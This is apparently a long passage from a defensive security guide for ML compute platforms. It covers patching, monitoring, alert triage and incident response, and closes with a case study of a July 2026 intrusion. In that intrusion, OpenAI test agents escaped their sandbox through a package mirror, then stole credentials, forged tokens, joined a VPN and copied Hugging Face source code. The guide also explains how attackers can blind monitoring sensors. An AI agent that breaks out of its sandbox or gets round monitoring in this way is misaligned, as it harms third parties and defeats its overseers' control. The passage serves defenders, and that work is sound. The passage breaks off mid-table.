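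JFrog fixed its cloud service, but customers who run Artifactory themselves have to install the update. Willison (2026), a software developer, found eight flaws credited to OpenAI in the release notes for version 7.161.15. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that, according to those notes, attackers could chain several flaws into a critical attack if the operator allowed access without a login. That setting is off by default and should stay off. When the fixes came out, JFrog had not disclosed which flaws the agents used or what access they started with, so requiring a login might not have stopped them.

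A safer design splits the mirror into two servers. The outer server downloads packages from the internet and has no connection to any workload. It passes approved files to the inner server, which has no internet access and is read-only for jobs. Untrusted workloads should have their own inner server, so that if they take it over, they can't use it to reach other jobs.

Jobs can also check the packages they download from the mirror. If a project keeps a list of package digests in its code repository, the installer can refuse any file that doesn't match. An attacker would then need to change both the mirror and the repository, provided the same administrator account doesn't control both.

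### Why GPU nodes are slow to patch

Checking new files does not protect against flaws in software that is already running. NVIDIAScape and the kernel escapes of 2026 all involved flaws in components that every node needs, and those components depend on each other's versions.

| Component | What it has to match | What an update interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | GPU and network drivers built for that version | Everything on the node, which has to restart |
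| GPU driver | The kernel, the GPU's firmware and the software inside containers | Every program using the node's GPUs |
| Container toolkit | The driver and the container runtime | Usually only containers that are about to start |
| GPU or network card firmware | The driver | Usually everything on the node |

A kernel patch may therefore require a new driver, and the new driver may not work with an older container. The operator has to test the kernel, driver and container together on a few nodes with a real training job, including its network traffic, before updating the rest. By contrast, operators can often update the container toolkit without stopping jobs, so they have little excuse for running an old version.

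Suppose a cluster has 1,000 nodes with eight GPUs each, and the operator updates 5% of the nodes at a time. If each batch takes 45 minutes, all 20 batches take 15 hours. Each node is out of use for 45 minutes, so the cluster loses 6,000 GPU-hours in total, about 3% of its daily capacity.

Large jobs complicate updates. A job on 4,096 GPUs occupies 512 of those nodes, and updating any one of them usually interrupts the whole job. If the job saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, an interruption at a random moment loses 15 minutes of work on average, or 1,024 GPU-hours. Updating its nodes in the normal batches of 50 would interrupt the job 11 times. If there are no spare nodes, the whole job must also wait 45 minutes for each batch.

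| How the operator updates the job's 512 nodes | Work lost (GPU-hours) | Waiting (GPU-hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 11 batches, at random moments | 11,264 | 33,792 | 45,056 |
| All at once, at a random moment | 1,024 | 3,072 | 4,096 |
| All at once, just after a checkpoint | Almost none | 3,072 | About 3,100 |

The operator should update the other 488 nodes first. That takes ten batches, or seven and a half hours, and any fault in the update should show up before it reaches the big job. The job then stops once, for 45 minutes, just after a checkpoint. At $3 to $4 per GPU-hour, the pause costs roughly $9,000 to $12,000, plus restart time. It takes up about 0.1% of a month-long job.

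So the GPU time lost to a restart is a weak reason to leave a serious flaw unpatched for weeks. The risk of a bad update is a better reason, because a faulty driver that stopped the same job for a day would waste 98,304 GPU-hours, about 32 times as many as the planned pause.

### How long an operator can wait

Attackers may exploit a flaw before anyone has published it, as OpenAI's agents did with Artifactory. Attackers were using React2Shell heavily in December 2025, the month it became public. CISA listed IPv6 Frag Escape as exploited within about eight weeks of its publication. The first attack may have come much earlier, because CISA lists a flaw only after it has evidence of exploitation.

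These are well-known cases, and most published flaws never lead to a known attack. But an operator can't tell in advance which ones will, and Depthfirst's warning that AI tools shorten the time needed to write an attack applies to every flaw. A 15-hour rollout is short compared with several weeks, and most of the delay comes before it starts, while the operator waits for an advisory, a compatible driver or the end of a job. An operator who begins two days of testing on the day the fix is released could finish the rollout within three days. That would probably be soon enough for many flaws, but not for one that attackers use on the first day.

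Until the patch is in place, the operator has to make the flaw harder to reach. Sometimes changing one setting is enough, such as disabling the hook that NVIDIAScape exploits or turning off nested virtualization for Januscape. Some Linux vendors also provide live patches, which fix a running kernel without a restart, but these don't cover NVIDIA's driver or all kernel flaws.

If a flaw lets a container take over its node, untrusted code should move to patched nodes first. The operator can patch a small group of nodes immediately and send customers' jobs and unknown images only there. The remaining nodes can finish their current jobs but accept no new ones, so each can be patched when its last job ends.

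Patching nodes between jobs works only if jobs end. A platform that limits jobs to seven days, and lets them resume from a checkpoint as new jobs, can patch every node within about a week without cutting any job short. If the platform allows longer jobs, their owners should agree in advance to a deadline for urgent patches, after which the operator stops the job at its next checkpoint.

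## Monitoring running workloads and responding to a compromise

An operator who patches every node within three days still leaves attackers three days to exploit a known flaw, and some attackers use flaws that nobody has published. Monitoring helps the operator detect attackers who get in. The evidence of an attack is scattered across several logs that each record a different part of it, and nearly all the entries in those logs come from harmless activity.

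### Where the evidence comes from

Monitoring tools on a node mostly rely on eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel. The tools attach these programs to the places where the kernel handles system calls, to record whenever a workload starts a program, opens a file or makes a connection.

Falco and Tetragon are open-source tools for monitoring running workloads. Falco collects system calls, compares them with a set of rules and sends an alert when one matches. Tetragon filters events inside the kernel, which keeps overhead low because only the relevant ones leave it. Both can attach the pod's name to each event.

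A system call's arguments can mislead a sensor. Aqua Security's *Tracee's Security Model*, which documents one such sensor, gives the example of a program that asks the kernel to run `/bin/ls` and changes the name to `/bin/bash` just after the sensor has read it, so the sensor reports `/bin/ls` when the kernel actually runs `/bin/bash`. The kernel's security hooks, where SELinux and AppArmor make their decisions, are much harder to fool this way, so the most important rules should use them.

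Default settings also leave gaps. Falco (2025) listed 90 rules, of which only 25 came with the standard package. The rule that detects containers contacting the cloud metadata service was one of the other 65, so an operator has to install it separately. Tetragon's standard installation leaves out events from `kube-system` to reduce noise, so it would also leave out the activity of an attacker who can start pods there.

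The Kubernetes audit log records requests to the API server, including who sent each one, when, from what address and about which object. Kubernetes' *Auditing* explains that the API server logs nothing unless the operator gives it a policy file. The first rule in the file that matches a request decides how much to record, so a broad "don't log" rule near the top can prevent the rules below it from taking effect. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* adds that a request matching no rule goes unrecorded. For Secrets, the policy should record who asked and when, but not the response, which would copy the passwords into the log. The audit log misses commands sent directly to a kubelet, because these never pass through the API server.

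Cloud providers keep their own logs of who obtained credentials and what they did with them. These logs often omit routine reads until the customer turns on a second, more detailed log. Google Cloud recommends turning it on for sensitive operations, such as the use of encryption keys, and logging all access to stored models. Without the detailed log, someone could download model weights from a storage bucket and leave no record in the provider's logs.

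Network flow logs record which addresses communicated, when, and how much data they sent, but usually not the content. The *Threat Model* for Cilium, a network plugin, describes Cilium's flow log as a reliable record of the connections a compromised pod makes.

GPU telemetry covers power, temperature, memory use and errors. For security, it is most useful when compared with the scheduler's records. A GPU running at full power with no job assigned may be mining cryptocurrency, and a sudden run of memory errors may be a sign of a Rowhammer attack. The exporter that publishes these figures also needs protection, as the DCGM Exporter flaw showed.

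### One stolen token, source by source

Suppose a malicious package runs inside a training container, in a namespace with no egress restrictions. It reads the pod's service-account token, connects to the API server, checks what the account is allowed to do and tries to list Secrets. It then calls the cloud's identity service to find out which cloud identity it has. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, identifies much the same sequence in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

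| Step | Sensor on the node | Network flows | Kubernetes audit log | Cloud identity log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the token | File, program and pod | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Connects to the API server | Program and destination | Pod and destination | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| Checks its permissions and lists Secrets | Encrypted traffic | Amount of traffic | Account, request, source address and result | Nothing |
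| Checks its cloud identity | Program and destination | Pod and destination | Nothing | Identity, source address and time |

GPU telemetry shows no change at any step.

The first step is a weak signal because any program that legitimately uses the Kubernetes API reads the same file. Some sensors also miss it. Elastic's *Kubelet Certificate File Access Detected via Defend for Containers* notes that the company's container sensor does not log files that a program opens only for reading. The sensor could still catch an intruder who starts a separate program to print the token, but probably not a Python package that opens the file itself.

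For the second step, Falco's standard package has a rule that alerts when an unexpected container contacts the API server. In a namespace like `training-a`, the network policy blocks that connection, and the flow log can record the refusal. Training jobs rarely have a reason to contact the API server, so the refusal is worth an alert.

The third step gives the clearest evidence because an account that has only ever run training jobs requests every Secret in the cluster. The audit log records which account made the request, whether or not the API server grants it. If the attacker copies the token and uses it from another machine, the node's sensor would record nothing after the copy, but the audit log would show the account's requests coming from an unfamiliar address.

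Identifying both the program and the request takes more than one source, because the node's sensor identifies only the program and the audit log only the request. Elastic advises collecting the sensor's data, the audit log and the cloud's log. Investigators can then match the records by pod, account and time.

### What the sensors miss

| Blind spot | Why the node's sensor misses it | What can partly replace it |
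|---|---|---|
| Code inside the GPU | The GPU does its work without making system calls | Power use, memory errors, the scheduler's records |
| RDMA traffic | The network card moves the data without the kernel | Counters on network cards and switches |
| Processes in a microVM | The microVM's own kernel handles their system calls | A second sensor inside, and the microVM's network traffic |
| A node whose kernel the attacker controls | The attacker can stop the sensor or change its reports | Evidence from other machines |

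From the host, a microVM looks like one hypervisor process that uses memory and sends traffic. Running untrusted code in microVMs therefore isolates it better but makes it harder for the operator to see what the code does. A sensor inside the microVM restores some visibility, but an attacker with root access there can turn it off.

The last row is the most serious case. Aqua Security assumes that the kernel is sound when its tool starts, and offers only "best-effort detection" against attackers who later gain control of the kernel. Tetragon's *Threat Model* concludes that nobody can trust monitoring data from a node where an attacker has root. The attacker can also send false events to mislead investigators. NSA's *Threat Model* describes a project to protect an eBPF tool from a privileged user who tries to kill it or tamper with its data. This protection makes the tool harder to disable,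 but the tool still runs in the kernel it monitors.

Cilium's flow log depends on the same kernel, so the two sources are not independent layers of detection. An attacker with root on the node can defeat both at once.

### Moving the logs out of reach

The sensor should send each event to another machine within seconds, so that an attacker who later takes over the node cannot tamper with the record. The storage there should accept new records but not let anyone change or delete old ones, and it should belong to a separate cloud account that the cluster's administrators do not control. The logs should also be private, since an intruder could use them to learn which actions the operator watches for.

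The API server can send audit events straight to an outside service, but by default it collects them into batches and may wait 30 seconds before sending one. It holds up to 10,000 events and discards any that don't fit. At the default limits it sends about 4,000 events per second, in ten batches of 400. If requests produced 6,000 per second, the buffer would fill in about five seconds and events would be lost. Writing to a local file is more reliable because the API server normally records each event before it answers the request. A separate program can then forward the file as it grows. A slow disk will slow the API server, so the operator should test this setup under load.

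Attackers can also flood the node's sensor with harmless events. Tetragon can limit how many events it records from each container, so that one job can't crowd out the rest. It sends a notice when it applies the limit, and an operator should investigate because the container's next actions may be missing from the log. A node that stops sending events should also trigger an alert.

Some detection has to run outside the cluster. Tetragon stores its policies as Kubernetes objects, so anyone who can edit them through the API server can turn off monitoring on every node. The cloud's identity log, the storage service's access log and a firewall at the network's edge keep working in that case. They would also record much of the most important activity, such as someone reading the model weights or sending them out of the network.

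### Four true alerts among 504

Detection rules have to handle a large number of events. Cisco (2026) reports 130,000 to 160,000 runtime events a day from a test cluster of five machines. At the same rate per machine, a platform with about 160 to 190 machines would produce 5 million events a day.

Suppose 5 of those 5 million events are malicious. A rule that catches 80% of malicious events and misfires on 0.01% of harmless ones will catch four of the five and raise about 500 false alerts. Someone then has to find the four real alerts among about 504. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, that is 84 hours of work every day.

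Now suppose the operator raises an alert only when a second, independent signal also fires. This signal also catches 80% of malicious events but misfires on 1% of harmless ones. On average, it confirms 3.2 of the four true alerts and 5 of the 500 false ones. That leaves about eight alerts, three of them true, which one person can check in less than an hour and a half.

| Rule | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true |
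|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |
| Both signals, independent | 3.2 | 5 | 39% |
| Both signals, half the false alerts shared | 3.2 | 253 | 1.3% |

Here, the two signals are independent if a false alarm from the first makes the second no more likely than usual to raise a false alarm on the same event, and if the second still has its usual 80% chance of detecting a malicious event that the first has detected.

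The last row shows what happens when the first condition fails. Suppose a new version of a popular training library starts reading the token and calling the API server for a harmless reason. Both signals will fire every time it does this, and if such events make up half of the first signal's false alerts, the second signal barely helps. Two rules that use the same sensor are especially likely to share mistakes. The node's sensor and the API server's audit log are a better pair, though a harmless change to a job can still trigger both.

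Requiring a second signal also increases misses. Out of five malicious events, the first signal alone misses one on average, and the pair misses 1.8. This matters less if all five events belong to the same attack, because the operator needs to catch only one of them. If the misses are independent, the pair has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one. That figure is optimistic, because an attacker who knows how to avoid a rule will probably avoid it every time.

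Elastic warns that rules requiring a sequence of events are easier to evade than rules for a single serious outcome. So the operator should keep a few rules that alert on a single event that almost never happens innocently. The easiest to set up uses a decoy, a Secret that no program uses, and alerts on any attempt to read it by name. Backup tools and some controllers list every Secret, so the rule has to exclude them, but few other readers would have a legitimate reason to access it.

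For weaker signals, Cisco's design adds up the risk from many events and raises a finding only when the total passes a threshold. As with the second signal, the events need to be independent, because five repeats of the same mistake can pass the threshold as easily as five different warnings.

### Alerting or blocking

An alert leaves the attack running until somebody responds. Blocking can stop it at once, but every false alert then interrupts legitimate work.

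The tools can block an action by making a system call fail, so that the program gets an error instead of the file it wanted, or by killing the program. Tetragon's *Enforcement* explains that killing a program during a write may not stop the data from reaching the file, so a rule that has to prevent the write should also make the call fail. Haesbaert, writing for Elastic, prefers returning an error where the kernel supports it, and treats killing the program as a fallback for older kernels and other types of processor.

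Returning an error also does much less damage than killing the job when the rule is wrong. A training script that is denied a token it didn't need may carry on as before, while killing the 4,096-GPU job in the earlier example would waste 1,024 GPU-hours on average. If 1% of the 500 daily false alerts hit that job, killing it each time would waste 5,120 GPU-hours a day, or about 5% of its work. At $3 to $4 per GPU-hour, that is $15,000 to $20,000 a day, not counting the time to restart.

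| Response | Suitable when | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only | The rule is new, or often wrong | Someone's time |
| Refuse one call | The job has no legitimate need for it | Usually small, but some programs crash |
| Cut the pod's outside connections | Data may be leaving | The job can't save checkpoints until someone restores them |
| Kill the job | Continued running could do serious harm | Work since the last checkpoint |

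Google Cloud recommends automating a response only when confidence is high enough that false alerts are rare. On the figures above, the first signal is far too unreliable to justify killing jobs automatically, and even the independent pair would be wrong more than half the time. Refusing a training pod's request to the metadata service is a good candidate for automation, since the network policy should have blocked it anyway. Short jobs can tolerate stricter rules than long ones because killing one by mistake loses less work.

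Operators can set a rule to only send alerts before they let it block anything. A few weeks of alerts will show which legitimate jobs the rule would have stopped. *Policy Enforcement*, from the open-source project Tetragon, gives example policies for watching a file and for protecting it that differ only in an added block specifying the action.

### Responding in order

The operator should decide who may stop a run before any incident occurs. The engineer on duty should be free to cut any job's outside connections at once, and to stop small jobs. For the largest runs, the operator can name a few people who must answer at any hour, and let the engineer decide if none of them replies within, say, 15 minutes. Otherwise an attack at night may continue until someone with authority responds.

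To isolate a compromised node, the operator stops the scheduler from placing new pods on it and blocks its traffic at a firewall or switch outside it. A Kubernetes network policy isn't enough if the attacker controls the node's kernel, and RDMA traffic needs a separate block on the fabric. The machine should stay switched on, since turning it off erases its memory.

Before deleting a suspicious pod, investigators should copy the node's memory and disk, the pod's description and the relevant logs, because deleting the pod also deletes its files. They should use the hypervisor or the cloud provider's tools where they can, because tools on the node may give false results. Ordinary snapshots leave out GPU memory, so if it could matter, someone has to copy it separately before the GPU resets.

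Responders should revoke every credential the attacker could have read on the node: the tokens of every pod there, the kubelet's certificate, the machine's cloud identity, and any Secrets or storage keys in use. If the attacker is using a stolen credential that works outside the node, one person should revoke it immediately while another preserves evidence. Cloud credentials may keep working until they expire unless the provider has a way to cancel them early.

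Cleaning an infected node is unreliable, so the operator should reinstall it from a trusted image, check the firmware and fix the flaw that let the attacker in before reconnecting it. The training job should restart from a checkpoint saved before the attack, because an attacker who could write to its storage may have altered later ones. For a job on 512 GPUs, going back a day discards 12,288 GPU-hours of work. The operator can use a digest stored out of the attacker's reach to check that a later checkpoint hasn't changed since it was saved, but this doesn't rule out tampering with the job before the save.

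Rebuilding a node doesn't shut out attackers who have given themselves administrator rights, as the UNC6426 attackers did in a victim's AWS account. Investigators should search the audit and cloud logs for everything created or changed since the first sign of compromise, particularly role bindings, service accounts, tokens, login keys, scheduled jobs and admission controllers. They should also compare the current configuration with a trusted copy, because the logs may have gaps. If they find a new account, they have to restart the investigation to find out what it reached.

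### When the signing key is stolen

Revoking tokens doesn't help if the attacker has the key that signs them. The control plane signs each service-account token with a private key, and the API server checks the signature with the matching public key. Deleting a pod invalidates its token, because the API server also checks that the pod still exists. But someone with the private key can create a new token for any existing account, including one with administrator rights. The API server can't distinguish this token from a legitimate one because its signature is valid.

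The operator has to replace the key itself:

1. Create a new key pair on a machine the attacker hasn't reached.
2. Make the control plane sign new tokens with the new private key.
3. Get fresh tokens to the programs that need them, restarting those that don't reload their tokens.
4. Remove the old public key from the API server, so that it rejects every token signed with the old private key.

In a planned replacement of the signing key, the API server accepts both the old and new keys for a while to avoid interruptions. After a theft, the attacker can keep forging valid tokens with the old key throughout that overlap, so the operator should keep it very short or skip it and accept an outage. Cloud identity services that trust the cluster's tokens must also stop accepting the old key, and they may keep a cached copy of it for some time.

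An ordinary worker node doesn't hold this key, but an attacker who reaches a control-plane machine or one of its backups may have it. That attacker may also have the key that signs the cluster's certificates, which also needs replacing. Building a new cluster may then be quicker and safer than repairing the old one.

### Drills and tests

A control can stop working without anyone noticing. Cisco's design calls for a default-deny network policy in every namespace used for AI, but the company says it has not tested whether the policy blocks movement between namespaces. It also had yet to run tests that deliberately make components fail. Testing the policy matters because Nanos and colleagues found a GPU provider whose default-deny policy was in place but did not work.

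Operators can run most such tests automatically, every day and after each upgrade:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Connect from one tenant's pod to another's | The connection fails and the flow log records it |
| Request credentials from the metadata service | The request fails and raises an alert |
| Create a privileged pod as an ordinary user | The API server refuses it |
| Read the decoy Secret | An alert reaches the person on duty |
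| Stop the sensor on one node | An alert reports that the node has gone silent |
| Load an unsigned image | Admission control rejects it |

Each test should check the whole path from the sensor to the person on duty, because an alert is useless if it goes to a mailbox nobody opens. The tests should run from an account that can do little harm, since an attacker could take it over and have their activity mistaken for a test.

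Drills test how people respond to a compromise. The team works through an invented incident and times each stage, from the first event to the first alert, then to a human decision, and then to isolation. Those times show whether the limit on outgoing traffic is low enough. If isolation takes 45 minutes, a thief can send about 3.4 terabytes at 10 gigabits per second, enough to steal an entire 140-gigabyte model long before anyone acts. At 10 megabits per second, the thief can send only 3.4 gigabytes, or about 2% of the model.

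Some drills should happen at night, and some with the usual login service switched off, because an attacker might disable it. The team should also replace the signing key in a test cluster at least once, so that the first attempt doesn't come during an attack. The same exercise should include restoring a job from an old checkpoint, since a backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete.

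## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, control by control

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 crossed nearly every kind of boundary described so far, and both companies involved have published detailed accounts. An operator can use these accounts to practise auditing a whole platform by asking at each boundary which control was in place, what it depended on and what would have limited the damage.

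The attackers were the OpenAI test agents that got around a block on direct internet access through their shared package service. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls this design a classic isolation failure.

### How far the agents got

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew who had attacked it. A fuller reconstruction, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. OpenAI gives these times for the main steps:

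| Time (UTC) | What the agents had reached |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | Credentials from one worker that processes datasets |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Running their own commands on a worker |
| 11 July, 20:18 | A VPN key from the cluster's Secrets |
| Around midnight | A list of about 54 clusters, through one access tool |
| Early on 12 July | A privileged pod in another cluster |
| 12 July, 22:59 | An outside machine connected to the company's VPN |
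| 13 July, 00:50 | Copies of private source code |

OpenAI also reports that the agents ran code on 41 workers and went from a single pod to administrative access in several clusters in under 13 hours. The agents could see the names of about 54 clusters, but OpenAI reports that they created pods in only two.

According to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. Many of these took place outside Hugging Face's systems, because the agents first took over a third party's machine and worked from there. In noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the daily counts total 4,914 actions for 9 and 10 July, before any credentials left a Hugging Face worker. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, an average of more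 than five a minute.

The two companies' accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction (Fortune, 2026). SC Media's *Dead drops in public* provides some outside evidence. It reports that a threat-intelligence team found two public repositories where the agents had stored files. The team retrieved 510 of the 544 objects in them. The uploads span about eight and a half hours, roughly 8% of the campaign, but the agents were expanding their access during that time.

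### From a public dataset to a worker's credentials

Anyone with an account can publish a dataset on Hugging Face. The company's dataset workers then open it to show a preview on the website. The agents used account tokens that some users had leaked, but a new account would probably have worked as well, so requiring a login provided very little protection.

The main control at this boundary was the loader, the program that reads a dataset's configuration and decides which files to open. It had two flaws. In its first notice, Hugging Face described both as ways to run code, but it later explained that one only returned files from the worker. This flaw was enough to steal credentials because the worker kept production secrets in its environment variables.

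Putting the worker in a microVM would not have prevented this theft, because the secrets were inside the worker. In a safer design, the program that opens untrusted files has no credentials. One service fetches the dataset and passes it to that program, and another collects the preview. This adds a copying step to every preview and two more services to maintain, but a flaw in the loader would expose little beyond the dataset.

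All 41 workers ran the same loader, so a malicious file that worked on one would work on all of them. Spreading the workers across cloud regions protected the service against a regional power failure but not against such a file. OpenAI reports that the agents harvested credentials from workers in four cloud regions.

An ordinary egress allowlist would also not have stopped some of the stolen data, because it left through Hugging Face's own public website, which the workers had reason to contact. A proxy that let workers download datasets but not upload them would have blocked one of the routes through the site. The previews were another route, and closing it required fixing the loader.

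### From the worker to the node

Once the agents could run commands on a worker, the next barriers were its container and the permissions of its accounts. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) concludes that nearly every later step used credentials the platform was built to accept or permissions it had already granted. For example, the worker could obtain its node's cloud credentials from the metadata service, and one role let its holder create pods anywhere in the cluster.

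The agents gained root on at least one production node. According to OpenAI, they used Kubernetes permissions and a privileged workload rather than a kernel flaw, so a fully patched kernel would not have stopped them. iximiuz Labs advises operators to respond to such attacks by no longer running untrusted workloads on a shared kernel. This is good advice for a worker that opens untrusted files, but an account that can create a privileged pod on the host can bypass a microVM. Container isolation depended on the permission rules, which were too loose.

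It would have helped most to limit the pod-creating role to the namespaces that needed it and to use an admission rule to reject privileged pods everywhere else. The platform's own software needs exemptions from such a rule, and trackr.live reports that the agents used tokens belonging to a storage driver, which would usually be exempt. Operators should therefore audit what each exempt account can do outside its own job.

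### The refusal that held

One of the agents logged in to the cluster with a node's temporary credentials. The cluster let it read that node's record and its pod, but refused its requests for wider listings and for Secrets.

OpenAI doesn't name the control that blocked the request. Kubernetes has a Node authorizer that works this way, letting a kubelet read only what it needs for the pods assigned to its node. The check runs at the API server, so it still works when an attacker controls the whole node.

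Despite the refusal, other agents read some of the Secrets with a worker's service-account token. Two identities were available from the same worker, and the cluster properly limited only one. An audit that tested only the node's credentials would have missed this.

A refusal like this is also a good trigger for an alert. A healthy node doesn't need to request Secrets across the cluster, so an operator could page someone after the first attempt.

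### One Secret with 136 keys

According to trackr.live, one production Secret contained 136 keys. Kubernetes can restrict an account to particular Secrets, but not to particular keys within a Secret. Any program that needed one of the keys therefore had to be able to read all 136.

Most of the remaining damage followed from access to these Secrets:

```
worker's service account      →  cluster Secrets
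cluster Secrets               →  connector credential
cluster Secrets               →  VPN key
cluster Secrets               →  source-code key
connector credential          →  administrator rights in other clusters
VPN key                       →  the internal network
source-code key + VPN key     →  protected source code
```

Giving each program its own Secret would have removed some of these arrows, since a dataset worker doesn't need a VPN key. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly concludes that exposed service credentials enabled most of the intrusion, and that the remedy is still narrow permissions and credentials that expire.

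The agents also obtained signing material. OpenAI reports that an agent used it to forge a token and download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. Hugging Face's storage service checked the token and accepted it, so the permission check worked as designed. To limit this risk, an operator can keep the signing key inside a service that issues tokens but never releases the key. An attacker who takes over a program could still request tokens, but only while the program has access to the service, and the service would record each one.

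### From one cluster to the others

Hugging Face had divided its work among many clusters, which should have confined the damage to one of them. But one tool managed access to all of them, and the agents found the credential for that tool's connector. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* describes this as finding the one credential that covered everything.

trackr.live reports that several clusters shared this credential and that it belonged to `system:masters`, a built-in Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. Members of that group skip RBAC altogether, so no role or binding could have limited what the agents did with it.

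The companies describe the result differently. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face says the agents had full administrative rights on two clusters within one second. OpenAI reports administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another, and describes the first use of the credential as read-only. Both descriptions could be accurate if Hugging Face was describing what the credential allowed and OpenAI was describing what the agents did with it. What the credential allowed is more useful for an audit, because the next attacker may do more with the same access.

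If each cluster had had its own credential, stealing one would not have given access to several clusters. Managing about 54 sets of permissions is inconvenient, which is why companies buy or build a central access tool. The tool can keep most of its convenience if it issues each user a short-lived credential for one cluster and holds no permanent administrator credential that other programs can read.

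### The VPN and the source code

Hugging Face protected its source-code repositories with a network restriction as well as a login. The agents got around the network restriction by using the stolen VPN key to join an outside machine to the internal network, so the repositories treated its traffic as internal.

The agents found the keys to both the login and the network limit in the cluster's Secrets. Anyone who could read those Secrets could defeat both controls, so the two layers were not as independent as they looked.

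OpenAI's timeline suggests that a short expiry time on the VPN key would have helped. The agents extracted the key at 20:18 on 11 July, and OpenAI records the outside machine joining the VPN at 22:59 the next day, almost 27 hours later. A key that lasted an hour would have expired long before then, although agents still running code inside the cluster might have fetched another.

Tailscale, which makes the VPN, acknowledges that safer defaults could have reduced the risk. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Tailscale визнала обмеження zero trust після інциденту з Hugging Face*, a Ukrainian trade-press summary of Tailscale's analysis, reports that the agents connected 181 outside machines to the VPN with a reusable, long-lived key. Each machine received the rights of Hugging Face's automated build system. Nobody found a flaw in the VPN software, which accepted the machines because the key was valid.

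Tailscale recommends replacing such keys with workload identity, and using flow logs to spot machines whose own logging is off, since the machine at the other end still logs each connection. The Ukrainian article notes that several of these remedies cost extra. More simply, operators could use the tools they already have to make each key single-use and raise an alert when a build system's key connects an unfamiliar machine. With 181 machines, they would have had many chances to notice.

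The weakness in source-code access was again a broad credential. trackr.live reports that the agents' token could write to repositories and open requests to merge changes. OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded four private repositories, changed one, and opened a draft request that started the company's automated checks. The change was never merged, released or deployed to production. A read-only token would have prevented the change, but the agents could still have downloaded the repositories.

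Hugging Face's own review found that its container images and published packages were clean, and that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the hacking benchmarks. It also found that the agents read some operational records of searches. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against reading too much into such statements, because the absence of an unauthorised package does not mean the attacker had no write access. The agents in this intrusion had write access and used it.

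### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face collects security events from its systems and uses a language model to sort likely attacks from routine noise. The company says it found the intrusion by correlating several signals.

The response was slower than the detection. TryHackMe, a security training site, says the system did not raise the alert's priority or call the engineer on duty, which delayed the company's response. Hugging Face's list of fixes supports this, because the company now promises that a serious signal will page someone within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion began on a Saturday, and the last action the company recovered was on Monday afternoon, about 58 hours after the first credentials left a worker.

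Elastic argues that its existing detection rules already cover the kinds of behaviour seen in this attack. That may be true, but the intrusion did trigger an alert, which did not wake anyone, and more rules would not have fixed that.

When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial language models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and says it finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. An operator who plans to use a language model in an investigation should test it on real attack data beforehand.

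The reconstruction also depended on luck, because it used logs that a more careful attacker would have deleted. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside machine they were using, and it built the timeline by matching those logs with its own records.

Willison quotes Hugging Face's lesson that speed makes ordinary weaknesses a bigger problem for defenders. An automated attacker can try more paths, replace a failed one sooner, and leave far more evidence for defenders to read.

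### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI's monitoring raised two alerts before the attack on Hugging Face and one after it. All three came at a weekend.

| Alert | What responders found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanning inside the research network, which they traced to a hacking evaluation | Advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An attacker with administrator control of the package service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and removed a shared credential |
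| 19 July | Unusual requests involving identities used by the package service | Began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours later |

The June alert came two weeks before the first credentials left Hugging Face. Investigators identified the right evaluation and saw that it was using the package service to get into other parts of the network, but they let it continue. An earlier warning had come around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent get unauthorised internet access.

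In July the responders did more, repairing the service, blocking the vulnerable parts and reporting the flaw to its developer the next day. But OpenAI restarted the hacking evaluations on 7 July, and an agent reached the public internet again just after midnight on 8 July. The responders had closed one path, but untrusted workloads could all still reach a service with an internet connection, which made other paths worth looking for.

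The 19 July alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the response was too slow to prevent further damage. Between the alert and the decision to stop the evaluations, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store and gained root on a node. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. Storing these with the platform's other secrets made monitoring depend on the systems it was supposed to monitor.

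OpenAI did not initially connect this alert with Hugging Face. It had contacted the company on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

The two companies' failures call for different remedies. Better paging helps if an alert reaches nobody. At OpenAI, people saw the first alert and decided to let the run continue, so faster paging probably wouldn't have changed the decision. They needed a rule about when to stop. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert from its new monitoring is false. It is also working on tools that would stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

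### What each company says it has changed

According to its 16 July notice, Hugging Face closed the two dataset flaws, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and tightened admission control on its clusters.

These changes address the first boundary and part of the second. The notice does not mention splitting the large Secret or giving each cluster its own connector credential. Replacing a stolen key locks out whoever stole it, but a new key with the same permissions would give the next thief the same access. The "additional guardrails" in the notice may cover this, but the notice does not describe them.

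OpenAI's August report goes into more detail:

| Area | Reported change |
|---|---|
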